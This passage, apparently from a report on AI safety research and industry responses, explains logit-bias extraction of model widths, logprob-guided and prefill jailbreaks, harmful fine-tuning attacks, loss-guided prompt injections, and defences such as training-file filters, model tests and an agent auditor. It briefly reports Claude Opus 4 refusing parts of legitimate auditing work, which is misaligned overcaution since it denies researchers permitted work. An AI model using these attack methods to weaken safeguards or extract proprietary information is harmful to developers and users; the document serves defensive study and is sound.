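Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness. Their paper, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, gives an estimate of GPT-3.5 Turbo's width, which OpenAI had asked the other team to withhold. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 full lists of probabilities from the model. The contributions dropped between the 4,600th and 4,650th directions, which suggested a width in that range. Finlayson and colleagues guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers traditionally use powers of two, and that faulty outputs had inflated the count. Most known models of that width have around 7 billion parameters, although GPT-3.5 Turbo could have many more if it used only some of them for each token. The researchers estimated that learning this sort of information about GPT-3.5 Turbo would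 cost under $1,000.

The measurement is more convincing than the guess based on the power-of-two rule. Faulty outputs can only increase the apparent width, so about 4,650 is a reasonable upper limit. But the rule has many exceptions, including babbage-002, whose width of 1,536 OpenAI confirmed to the other team.

Carlini and colleagues treated the discovery as a security flaw and suggested ways to fix it. Finlayson and colleagues saw it as an auditing tool, because the set of outputs a model can produce works as a signature that outsiders can use to check which model a company is serving. They argued that developers might do better to leave the access in place, since knowing the model's width would not let a competitor copy it, and customers would have more reason to trust a company they could check.

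### How a bias exposed the hidden logits

OpenAI's API reported logprobs for only the five most likely tokens out of about 100,000, so both teams used logit bias to recover the full set of logits.

Suppose the earlier three-token model, with logits 2, 1 and 0, is behind an API that reports only the two most likely tokens. An ordinary request returns -0.41 for the first token and -1.41 for the second, but nothing for the third. The customer then sends the same request with a bias of 5 on the third token, which raises its logit from 0 to 5 and makes it the most likely. The API now reports -0.07 for the third token and -3.07 for the first, a difference of 3. Since the bias added 5 to that difference, the gap without it must be -2:

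$$\ell_3-\ell_1 = (\log p_3' - \log p_1') - b = 3 - 5 = -2$$

Here *p*′ are the probabilities with the bias applied. The subtraction works because the difference between two tokens' logprobs equals the difference between their logits. The customer learns that the third token's logit is 2 below the first's, although the API never reported the third token's unbiased logprob.

An API that reports five logprobs reveals four new logits per request, because one of the five serves as the reference. Recovering all the logits for a 100,000-token vocabulary therefore takes 25,000 requests. Finding the width takes fewer requests than extracting the whole layer, since an attacker only needs logits for a number of tokens slightly larger than the width.

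### What OpenAI and Google changed

According to their blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers had known about the underlying method since 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. They notified the affected companies in December and waited the 90 days customary in security research for fixes. Google then changed its API, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both companies limited customers' ability to use logit bias and logprobs together. The researchers did not describe Google's change in more detail.

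OpenAI's change is clearer because its customers noticed it. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a customer also dated the change to March 3 and explained that a bias still influenced which token the model produced but no longer altered the logprobs. In *Logit_bias not working as expected*, another developer inferred that OpenAI had begun calculating the reported logprobs separately, using the logits from before it applied the bias.

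In the three-token example, a bias of 5 still makes the model write the third token about 94% of the time. But the API reports -0.41 and -1.41 for the first two tokens whatever the bias, so the customer learns nothing about the third. The API must also hide the logprob of a written token if that token is not among the most likely. Otherwise, a customer could force the model to write any token and read its logprob. According to a developer in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, OpenAI masks the logprobs of written tokens outside the top 20.

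Ordinary customers kept most of what they had. They could still read logprobs and use a bias to ban words or force a choice among labels. In *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a developer who dated the change to about March 4 noted that the API now offered the 20 most likely tokens instead of five. But some customers lost a useful technique. The one who reported the March 3 change had been putting a bias of 100 on a few chosen tokens so that the API would report probabilities for only those, and asked the forum for an alternative.

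The change made the attack more expensive but did not prevent it. An attacker without logprobs can adjust the biases until the model switches from one token to another, then calculate the gap between their logits from the bias at that point. Carlini and colleagues found that their most efficient method with logprobs took a quarter of a request per logit, while the best method without them took 3.7, about 15 times as many. They roughly estimated that the cost rose tenfold. At that rate, finding the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models would cost about $2,000 and $8,000, which a rival company could easily afford.

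Finlayson and colleagues also pointed out that an attacker only has to do the most expensive part once. Anyone with the result can then reconstruct a full list of probabilities from the probabilities of roughly as many tokens as the model's width, instead of the whole vocabulary. The researchers thought OpenAI was relying on the cost of the attack to protect its models.

Removing logit bias entirely would have stopped every method either team knew of. Anthropic had never offered it, and its models were not vulnerable. But customers had legitimate uses for the setting, and OpenAI kept it. As a compromise, Carlini and colleagues had proposed letting customers ban tokens but not make them more likely.

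There is good evidence that the research caused these changes. The companies knew about the attack before they acted, they made the changes before the paper came out, and the restriction closely resembles one the paper recommends. The researchers also said that OpenAI and Google had acted in response to the attack. An earlier change by OpenAI is harder to explain. In 2023 the company stopped customers from combining logprobs with a setting called echo, which together had returned the logprobs of every token in the customer's prompt. That combination would have made the extraction cheaper, but Carlini and colleagues don't say why OpenAI removed it.

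The commercial motive is harder to separate from the influence of the research here than with the fine-tuning filters. A model's width is mainly a trade secret, and competitors are the most likely to want it. The research showed OpenAI and Google that their secrets were leaking, which they already had a commercial reason to stop.

### Logprobs as a guide for jailbreaks

Logprobs can also help an attacker get past a model's refusals. They show how likely the model was to answer differently, which the text of a refusal doesn't, so the attacker can tell whether one failed attempt came closer than another.

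In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) compared attacks on models that offered different kinds of access, adapting their approach to each model. They used 50 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4, acting as judge, scored the answer 10, the highest score.

| Models | Access the successful attack used | Attack success rate |
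|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Llama-3 and Gemma | The model's weights, which are public | 100% |
| GPT-4o | Logprobs | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | The wording of the request alone | 100% |
| Claude 2.0, 2.1, 3 Haiku, 3 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet | Prefill | 100% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | An attack developed on GPT-4 Turbo | 100% |

The researchers found that the figure for Claude 2.1 is too high because the judge wrongly counted a number of its answers as harmful. They did not find many such errors for the other models.

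The table does not establish whether hiding logprobs protects a model. Anthropic hid them and its models fared no better than OpenAI's, but five of the six Claude models offered prefill, which lets an attacker directly control the start of the answer without needing logprobs. Isolating the effect of logprobs would require attacking the same model with and without them while prefill is switched off, a comparison the table does not include. A success rate of 100% also does not measure how much work each attack took, which hiding logprobs would be expected to increase.

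Claude 3 Sonnet is a more informative case because the attack on it used neither logprobs nor prefill. The researchers developed the attack on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and it also worked on Claude. A developer that hides its logprobs is therefore still exposed if attackers can develop attacks on another company's model, or on an open model whose probabilities anyone can calculate. GPT-3.5 Turbo exposed logprobs, but the researchers did not need them to reach a 100% attack success rate.

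Hiding logprobs makes it much harder for an attacker to measure progress on the target itself. The attacker could still estimate a probability by sending the same request many times and counting the answers. But estimating a probability of one in a thousand to within about 10% takes around 100,000 samples, whereas a single response with logprobs can contain the exact figure. Sending that many requests would be slow, cost money and might draw the developer's attention.

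Andriushchenko and colleagues reported that two earlier attacks on OpenAI's models depended on logit bias affecting the logprobs, and that both stopped working when OpenAI removed that effect in March 2024. The attack on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released two months later, worked with the logprobs that the API still returned.

OpenAI did not immediately withdraw logprobs from its next models after the jailbreak paper, though it would have had reason to if jailbreaks had been its main worry. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a developer posted a working request for 20 logprobs from a version of GPT-4.1 dated April 2025, a year after the paper first appeared.

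### What the newest models return

OpenAI has since stopped offering logprobs on its most capable models. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, does not support them. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers of the GPT-6 family to remove logprobs from their requests unless they turn off reasoning, the work these models do before they answer. Customers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which implies that these three models can still return logprobs, but they cannot turn it off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17 does not mention logprobs.

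OpenAI gives no reason for the rule in either document. The rule is older than GPT-6. Developers in the thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* traced it to o1-preview, the company's first reasoning model. One customer there had used logprobs to judge how far to trust answers drawn from retrieved documents, but could no longer do so after moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message stating that reasoning models do not support logprobs.

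That thread also shows how difficult it can be to tell a deliberate restriction from a bug. One developer found that GPT-5.1 would return logprobs for five alternative tokens with reasoning turned off, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned one alternative and crashed when asked for two. Another developer later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but still got the error from its smaller version. These failures look like bugs, because a company that had decided to withhold the information would more likely have returned a clear refusal.

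The rule may exist because logprobs are less informative in a reasoning model. If the model has already settled on an answer in its reasoning, it may give that answer a probability near 1 even when the decision was close, which would mislead a customer who used the number as a measure of confidence. The rule may also be meant to prevent distillation, because a list of probabilities contains more information for training a rival model than the chosen word does.

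Protecting the model's width is a less convincing explanation. The last layer has the same width whether or not the model reasons first, so a developer trying to hide that width would have little reason to return logprobs in one mode and refuse them in the other. OpenAI's reason for also withdrawing the temperature setting from GPT-6 Astra is unclear. It may have been simplifying the controls for reasoning models generally, but Carlini and colleagues had warned that an unrestricted temperature setting might leak logits too.

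Google, by contrast, expanded access to logprobs for a time. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, some early users of Gemini, the successor to PaLM-2, reported that the API allowed only a few logprobs requests a day, and others reported that it rejected them. In July 2025 Google officially introduced the feature on Vertex AI, its cloud platform for businesses. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) promoted it to developers as a way to see why a model chose one word over another.

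Support has been unreliable since then. A customer reported in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* that requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash had worked one day and failed the next. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, another described the same sudden loss on preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, with an error message that the model did not support the feature. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, could get logprobs from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from the two newer models, and asked Google whether this was a bug or a decision. Google's newer Interactions API also lacks the settings for requesting logprobs, according to *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*.

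These reports come from customers and do not cover Gemini 4. They also contain no evidence of a link to the 2024 research. The original attack required logit bias, which Gemini did not offer, according to a complaint from a customer moving from OpenAI. If Google deliberately withdrew logprobs from its newer models, it probably had another reason.

Anthropic did not expose Claude's logprobs in 2024, when Andriushchenko and colleagues tested its models, and it does not return them now. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* explains that customers can reach Claude through software written for OpenAI's models. The list of settings in the Chinese edition, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, marks logprobs as ignored, so a request for them causes no error but returns none. The same list shows that Claude 4.7 and later models reject temperatures below 1, so customers of these models, like those of GPT-6 Astra, have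 lost a control over how the model chooses its words.

### What 20 logprobs still reveal

Logprobs returned by an API can leak information even without logit bias. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando et al., ICLR 2026) shows that a single response can reveal which number format a model uses for its logits.

Computers store numbers with limited precision. The FP32 format uses 32 bits for each number. BF16 uses 16 bits, which can save memory and computing time but leaves larger gaps between the values it can represent. For numbers between 16 and 32, for example, neighbouring BF16 values are 0.125 apart, while neighbouring FP32 values are about 0.000002 apart.

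Logprobs are the stored logits shifted by a constant, so the gaps between them can still reveal the format. Suppose a model's three highest logits are 21.5, 20.125 and 18.75, and only these tokens have any noticeable probability. The API would report about -0.275, -1.650 and -3.025. Both gaps are 1.375, an exact multiple of 0.125. Two such gaps could be a coincidence, but 19 would be very unlikely if the model stored its logits in a finer format. Zhang and colleagues search for a constant that, added to all 20 logprobs, makes each one a value that a given format can represent.

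The method reliably distinguished four number formats. It indicated that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 used FP32 for their logits, while the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16. The format is less sensitive than a model's width, but it gives competitors some information about how OpenAI runs its models. OpenAI's 2024 change doesn't prevent this, because the method uses the unbiased logprobs that the company kept. A developer could round the reported values more coarsely, which would obscure the pattern but still let customers rank answers or sort headlines.

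## 2024 and 2025: screening the training data, then testing the trained model

The companies selling fine-tuning built a review around each job. Limiting what the API returned, as developers did after the logprob attack, would not have worked because the altered model is what the customer pays for. By 2025 the review could include a filter on the uploaded file, safeguards during training, a test of the finished model, and monitoring of its answers in use. The companies describe some stages in detail and others in a single phrase, so Microsoft's and OpenAI's practices are easier to establish than Google's.

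### Screening the file

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service and has published more than OpenAI has about how it checks training files. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, the system scans the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds material above a set severity, the job fails before training starts. The customer receives a message naming the types of harm and pays nothing. Customers cannot adjust the thresholds, and any custom filter settings for ordinary requests do not apply.

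Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs a similar check on Bedrock, its service for renting models from several developers. Customers could use Bedrock to fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues* lists an error for jobs whose materials may conflict with Anthropic's terms. It advises customers to look for content that breaks Anthropic's usage policies and to contact support if the problem continues. Unlike Azure's message, the error does not name a type of harm, so an honest customer has less help finding the content that caused it.

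A filter of this kind usually scores each example separately and rejects the file if too many fail. Training works on the examples together. In its simplest form, one training step changes the weights θ by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta \sum_{i} \nabla_\theta L(x_i)$$

where *L*(*xᵢ*) is the loss on example *i*, ∇ is its slope with respect to the weights, and η is the learning rate, which sets how large a step to take. The filter checks every *xᵢ* but not the sum, and a sum of tiny pushes in the same direction can be large.

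Suppose a model has a 1% chance of complying with some harmful request, and each example in a fine-tuning file raises the log-odds of complying by 0.02. One example raises the chance from 1% to 1.02%. Three hundred examples raise the log-odds by 6, which multiplies the odds by about 400 and brings the chance to 80%. Real training is much less regular, but in 2023 fine-tuning on harmless instruction sets did weaken GPT-3.5's refusals, even though those sets contained nothing a filter should have caught.

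A stricter threshold would not solve the problem. A filter that rejected examples for a shift of 0.02 would reject much ordinary training data, since most of it also teaches the model to do what the user asks.

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) ran eight sets of adversarial training data through OpenAI's public Moderation API, which flagged nothing in most of them. It did flag 10.75% of the examples in an ordinary public collection of helpful answers, which the researchers had used to build two of the sets. One flagged passage was a meditation on why people fear death. In 2024 and 2025, researchers continued to weaken the refusals of commercial models whose developers were screening training data.

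### Safeguards during training

The developer runs the training, so it can also change how the model learns from the customer's file. The simplest method is to mix in safety examples, as Qi and colleagues had in 2023, and to minimise

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{customer}} + \lambda L_{\text{safety}}$$

where λ sets how much the safety examples count. In their trials this had repaired deliberate damage better than accidental damage. Setting λ high has its own cost. Li and colleagues, in their 2026 survey, count excessive refusal of harmless requests as a safety fault too, and a model trained too heavily on refusals may acquire it.

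Their survey also covers methods that restrict the direction in which training may move the weights. Suppose the developer has found a direction **d** that weakens refusals, and the customer's data calls for a change **g**. The developer can subtract the part of **g** that lies along **d**:

$$\mathbf{g}' = \mathbf{g} - \frac{\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert^2}\,\mathbf{d}$$

In a model with only two weights, if **g** is (3, 4) and **d** is (1, 0), the model receives the change (0, 4). If the developer has found the right direction, the customer keeps every part of the change that does not affect refusals. Finding that direction is difficult because a model has billions of weights, and a direction estimated from one set of harmful requests may miss others. A legitimate task may also need some of the change that the method removes.

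Egler and colleagues mention two further approaches. A developer can drop problematic examples and train on the rest, which inconveniences the customer less than rejecting the whole file. The developer can also steer the model's internal activity away from undesirable concepts during training. Li and colleagues tested defences under the same conditions and found that their effectiveness depended on both the model's architecture and the state of its safety training, so a good result on one model is weak evidence about another.

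It is hard to tell which commercial services use any of these methods. OpenAI's guide to supervised fine-tuning describes no such intervention. Anthropic came closest to claiming one on July 10, 2024, when it opened Claude 3 Haiku to fine-tuning on Bedrock as a preview. In *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024), the company assured customers that its "fine-tuning technique preserves the Claude 3 model family's low risk of harmful outputs", but it did not describe the technique or give any safety results. In its one measured example, which concerned usefulness, accuracy at classifying internet comments rose from 81.5% to 99.6%.

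During the preview, Anthropic also required customers to request access to fine-tuning and offered it in only one AWS region. The service became generally available on November 1, 2024, and AWS described Bedrock in *Fine-tuning for Anthropic’s Claude 3 Haiku model in Amazon Bedrock* as the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude. Customers had to buy dedicated computing capacity before they could use a customised model. This is ordinary cloud pricing and probably had nothing to do with safety, but it made an attack on Haiku more expensive than the 20-cent attack on GPT-3.5.

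### Testing the finished model

Microsoft announced both of its Azure checks on May 21, 2024, along with a public preview of GPT-4 fine-tuning. The second check runs after training, before the customer can deploy the model. It simulates a conversation with the model and looks for the same four types of harm as in the training file. If harmful answers exceed an acceptable rate, Microsoft withholds the model, tells the customer which types of harm it found, and again charges nothing for the training. Microsoft runs the test in a private workspace and keeps only a record of whether the model can be deployed, which matters to businesses whose training data is confidential.

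AliciaFrame (2024) gave Microsoft's reasons in a post on the company's blog, *Announcing Fine Tuning for GPT-4, AI Studio Support, and API improvements*. She wrote that one of customers' main worries was "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model could unintentionally lose its protections against harmful content, and that Microsoft also wanted to stop bad actors from adapting powerful models. Qi and colleagues had demonstrated both the accidental and the deliberate case seven months earlier, but the post cites no research, and customers could have raised the worry without reading any.

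Three months later, OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), dated August 20, told customers that the company continuously ran automated safety evaluations on fine-tuned models and monitored their use. It did not explain what the evaluations covered or what happened to a model that failed.

The company's guide to supervised fine-tuning later filled this in. After each job, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories:

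- violence
- sexual content, and separately sexual content involving minors
- hate, and separately hate that includes threats or violence
- threatening harassment
- instructions for self-harm, and separately expressions of an intent to self-harm
- instructions for illicit acts
- help with or praise for ideologies that OpenAI's policies prohibit
- advice that violates the policies
- sensitive data, and separately highly sensitive data

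Each category has its own pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks deployment if the model misses any of them. This is stricter than judging the average. If every category had the same number of tests, a model that failed 26% of them in one category and none in the other twelve would fail only 2% overall. OpenAI reports the results in the job's event log, so the customer can see which categories failed and change the training data. It also advises customers to run their own tests. The test existed by September 2025, when Egler and colleagues consulted this part of the guide, and it may have developed from the evaluations OpenAI announced in 2024.

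The choice of categories affects which damage a test can find. Qi and colleagues had found that fine-tuned models gave weaker refusals on fraud and malware, among other subjects, but neither falls squarely under Azure's four types of harm. A customised model could therefore become willing to help with fraud and still pass, at least as Microsoft describes the test. OpenAI's category for illicit acts should cover fraud, and probably malware.

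Amazon's test is known mainly from a warning about billing. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* warns customers that they may have to pay for a failed fine-tuning job if automated tests find the model's responses inconsistent with the model developer's terms. Microsoft, by contrast, absorbs the cost of a failure. The warning implies that AWS tests finished models, but it does not give the number or subjects of the test questions. A later edition for AWS's separate European cloud no longer mentions the tests. This is weak evidence that they have stopped, because the troubleshooting page for the same cloud still lists the error about Anthropic's terms.

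There is less evidence that Google runs a test that could block a tuned model. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes an automatic evaluation that runs after training, but customers can choose not to use it. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared the companies. Its *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) records that "safety mitigations are in place" for fine-tuning Gemini 2.0 Flash, and uses the same words for Anthropic's and OpenAI's services. It does not explain the mitigations, and its reference for Google is a page on safety settings, which control filters on a model's answers. The entry therefore does not establish that Google tests tuned models before customers deploy them.

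The same comparison found no tamper-resistant safeguards in the open-weight models from Meta, DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI. By 2025 several developers of closed models were using their control over fine-tuning to intervene, though outsiders could not easily judge how well this worked.

No company's announcement credits published research for these tests. However, OpenAI's August 2024 post thanks Eric Wallace, whom Egler and colleagues cite as a co-author of a 2024 paper on attacks against fine-tuning services. Someone involved in the launch therefore knew the research at first hand, although this does not prove that it led to the tests. Preventing copying is a poor explanation for the tests, because checking a model for hate speech or self-harm does not stop a rival from imitating it. Commercial interest may also have played a part. Microsoft made its checks a selling point by presenting them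 as an answer to a customer concern.

### Checking answers in use

A fine-tuned model can pass its test and still produce harmful answers later, in response to requests the test did not cover. AWS may run its classifiers on requests to fine-tuned models and on the models' answers. It uses the results to look for repeated violations and may share anonymised figures with the developer of the original model. If AWS suspects a violation, it can ask the customer for an explanation and suspend a customer who does not respond.

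Google relies on filters that block harmful answers before they reach the user. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes them as a barrier that does not directly influence the model's behaviour. Because the filters are separate from the model, fine-tuning that weakens the model's refusals leaves them unchanged. But customers can set the blocking thresholds of some filters, so a business that has loosened them for good reasons may rely more heavily on refusals that its own fine-tuning has weakened. Google Cloud also uses automated classifiers to look for abuse, and may log a customer's prompts if the classifiers detect something suspicious.

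These filters could be the most important protection for the school tutoring company in Qi and colleagues' example. Its model might narrowly pass a general test and still give a student a bad reply, which a filter on answers could catch.

### An auditor with access to everything

Each stage can miss harmful fine-tuning because it uses only part of the evidence. The file filter does not measure how the trained model will behave, and the people who write the model test do not know what was in the file. Some fine-tuned models behave normally on standard questions but harmfully on questions that resemble their training data, and a tester who had read the file would know to ask those questions.

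Sarah Egler and colleagues, including John Schulman of Thinking Machines Lab and Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, built an auditor that could do this. Egler worked on it through two research fellowships, one of them Anthropic's. Carlini was also the first author of the 2024 study on logprobs. The auditor is an AI agent, meaning a language model that can use software tools over many steps. It can read the training file, request a summary of it, run code, and ask the fine-tuned and original models the same questions to see what has changed. It can also give the fine-tuned model a standard test of 330 harmful requests, rewritten if necessary to suit what it found in the file. Before the customer can deploy the model, the auditor gives it a risk score from 0 to 10, with the evidence for that score.

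The researchers tested the auditor on 13 models that they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Eight reproduced published attacks, all of which had got past the existing defences. The other five were benign, including models trained on Kashmiri text, on the links between proteins and disease, and on insecure code written for teaching. The researchers audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, over 1,400 audits in all, because the auditor could reach different conclusions on different runs.

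A developer using the auditor must choose the score above which it treats a job as an attack. With a lower threshold, the auditor catches more attacks but also flags more honest customers. The table shows the share of attack audits that the auditor flagged at different false-alarm rates.

| What the auditor could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
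| Standard test of harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training file | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training file and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus a test adapted to the file | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus a summary of the file and the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The file was the most informative single source, and questioning the models without it was nearly useless. Adding free questioning to the file did not improve detection, but adapting the harm test to the file more than doubled the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate. This supports the idea behind the auditor, since neither a file filter nor a standard model test can provide an adapted test.

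The researchers' headline result is the 56.2% detection rate in the last row, at a threshold of 9. At that setting, the auditor caught each of the eight attacks at least some of the time. But the false-alarm rate is based on only five benign models, each audited 20 times, so a rate of 1% means one false alarm in 100 audits. Raising the threshold enough to eliminate that false alarm cut detection to 6.2%. With another five benign models, the figures in the first two columns could be quite different.

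Combining several audits may be a more stable design. The researchers had ten auditors examine each job using only the file and the two models, then gave their reports to another agent, which did its own investigation before scoring the job. This detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single auditor with the same tools.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate would burden a busy service. If 10,000 customers submitted jobs and ten were attackers, an auditor with the headline rates would flag five or six of the attackers and about 100 honest customers. A developer that blocked every flagged job would turn away about 18 honest customers for each attacker it stopped, so it would probably want a person to review the flags first.

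Some of these false alarms were arguably correct. The model trained on Kashmiri occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were incoherent and not much help. The researchers had labelled it benign because nobody had intended harm, so they counted flagging it as a false alarm. That scoring makes sense for catching attackers, but a company that had accidentally weakened its model would want to know, and a warning would serve it better than a rejected job. The auditor was more clearly wrong about the protein model, which it often gave a high risk score because it mistook the training data for false medical information.

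Developers could afford to use such a system. An audit with the file and the two models took several minutes and cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120. The more effective configurations cost more, and running ten audits per job multiplies the cost, but the total would still be small compared with the cost of training.

The auditing model was Claude Sonnet 4. In a comparison where auditors had only the file and the two models to work with, Sonnet 4 detected 20.3% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate and OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6%, while the open model Qwen 2.5 72B was less able to draw out harmful behaviour. The researchers avoided the more capable Claude Opus 4 because its safeguards led it to refuse parts of the work. Developers now have far stronger models, which might well do better if their safeguards let them handle the material.

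Egler and colleagues did not consider the auditor ready for commercial use because attackers could still often evade it. They also expected attackers to try to mislead the auditor, though their own attempts to distract it failed.

### When honest customers fail

Customers have used OpenAI's developer forum to complain about the company's checks. In the thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, a developer reported that OpenAI had rejected a file for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models as unsafe but accepted it for GPT-3.5. The developer had run every example through the public Moderation API at a very sensitive setting, and it had flagged none. Another customer replied that there was no point in spending time and money on a good dataset if OpenAI might block it a month later. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a developer described much the same experience and asked whether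 the fine-tuning filter was stricter than the public one or added up small risks across the whole file.

A developer in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* had trouble at the later stage, when the trained model was tested. The training data consisted of questions about analysing data and the steps for answering them. A model trained on it had passed OpenAI's safety test, but when the developer repeated the job with the same file and settings, the new model failed. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to stop this from happening again and suggested waiting a day or two before retrying. That sounds more like a fault in the service than a deliberate policy change.

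These forum threads are anecdotal and cannot establish how often OpenAI rejects good data. Other readers cannot inspect the files, a developer who calls a dataset clean may be mistaken, and people whose jobs succeed have no reason to post.

They do fit with other evidence that the public filter and the fine-tuning filter differ. Egler and colleagues found the reverse mismatch, where the public filter flagged about a tenth of an ordinary dataset but OpenAI let them train on it. Customers therefore cannot use the public filter to predict whether a file will pass. OpenAI has a reason to keep the details private, since precise rules would also help attackers, but honest customers have to work by trial and error.

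Some unexplained failures would occur even if OpenAI never changed anything. Suppose a category has 100 test questions and allows five bad answers. A model that gives a bad answer 4% of the time should pass, but by chance it would give more than five in about one test out of five. Testing more categories makes a wrongful failure more likely. If each of 13 categories wrongly failed 1% of good models, and the errors were independent, about 12% of good models would fail at least one.

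Some legitimate businesses also need training data that looks harmful. Anthropic's example for Claude 3 Haiku was a model that moderated internet comments, which had to be trained on insults, threats and explicit material. A content filter that could not distinguish labelling a threat from making one would reject the training file.

### The leak in the training report

Another problem with fine-tuning was the training loss, which companies report during a job so that customers can see whether it is going well. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the desired answer, so anyone who knows the loss can calculate the probability. If the answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the whole answer has a probability of 0.1 and a loss of 2.30. A fine-tuning service may therefore reveal information that the company has restricted in its ordinary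 API.

Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fun-tuning* that attackers could use this leak. With the same access as any developer who signed up for Google's Gemini API, they used the reported losses to improve prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in an email, web page or piece of code so that a victim's AI assistant will read and obey them. On a standard set of test cases, the improved injections succeeded 82.0% of the time against Gemini 1.0 Pro and 65.3% against Gemini 1.5 Flash, compared with baseline rates of 42.5% and 27.5%. An attack cost less than $10 but took 15 to 60 hours.

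The earlier safeguards were of little use here. Safety-testing the trained model would do little because the attackers wanted the numbers and did not need the model. Screening the training file would not reliably help either, because the data need not contain anything that breaks a content policy.

The researchers informed Google on November 18, 2024, and Google changed the service in early April 2025. It told them that it had "constrained the API parameters that they were relying on". Customers could no longer choose extremely small learning rates, and the minimum batch size for each training step rose from one example to four. With a larger batch, customers see only the average loss across its examples. If four examples have losses of 2.3, 0.4, 1.1 and 4.2, the customer sees 2.0 and cannot tell how much each example contributed. A customer training on thousands of examples can still see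 whether the average is falling.

Of all the changes to fine-tuning in these two years, this one has the clearest link to research, because Google told the researchers it was a response to their attack. OpenAI also began to enforce a minimum learning rate around January 2025, but the researchers did not know why. The date and content of that change suggest a response to the same work, but Labunets and colleagues had not reported anything to OpenAI. The company could have noticed unusual jobs while they were testing its GPT-4 models, or it could have made the change for its own reasons.

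Google could have stopped reporting the loss, but customers depend on it. A falling loss shows that the model is learning the task. If the loss on a separate set of validation examples stops falling, the model is probably starting to memorise the training data, and further training wastes money and may make the model worse. Bedrock customers can choose to have a job end automatically at that point. Microsoft, in the same post that announced its safety tests, promised customers more complete validation figures after every pass through the data. Without such figures, customers would have to pay for the whole job and test the resulting model to find out whether the training had worked.

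Limits on the settings also make the service less useful. The best learning rate depends partly on the size of the dataset, and small rates often make training more stable. For this reason, Labunets and colleagues doubted that restricting customers' control would work as a general remedy, and they warned that a less useful service might not earn back its high running costs. Google evidently judged that few honest customers needed the settings it removed.

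The limits applied to the Gemini API, which no longer offers fine-tuning. Documentation for Google's software, hosted by Mintlify, directs customers to Vertex AI instead. In April 2025 the researchers tried to check whether Google had made the same change on Vertex AI, but authorisation errors prevented them.

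## Prefilling: from recommended technique to rejected request, 2024 to 2026

A prefilling attack required only one extra message at the end of an ordinary request, whereas a fine-tuning attack required a training file and a paid job, which gave the developer several chances to catch it. Anthropic still recommended prefilling to businesses, while OpenAI did not offer it. Employees of the two companies publicly discussed this difference in early 2025, and a year later Anthropic released a model that rejected prefilled requests.

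### What an opening brace was worth

The most common harmless use of prefilling was to get data in JSON, a text format that programs read easily and that usually starts with an opening brace. Suppose a company uses a model to extract the sender's name from 50,000 letters. If the model starts 4% of its answers with "Here is the name you asked for", the company's program fails on 2,000 of them. If the company prefills the brace, the model cannot add this preamble. The company can also prefill the label "name" and an opening quotation mark, so that the model only has to supply the name.

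This control over the start of an answer also made prefilling useful to attackers. In 2024, Andriushchenko and colleagues used it in successful attacks on five Claude models.

### The argument on LessWrong

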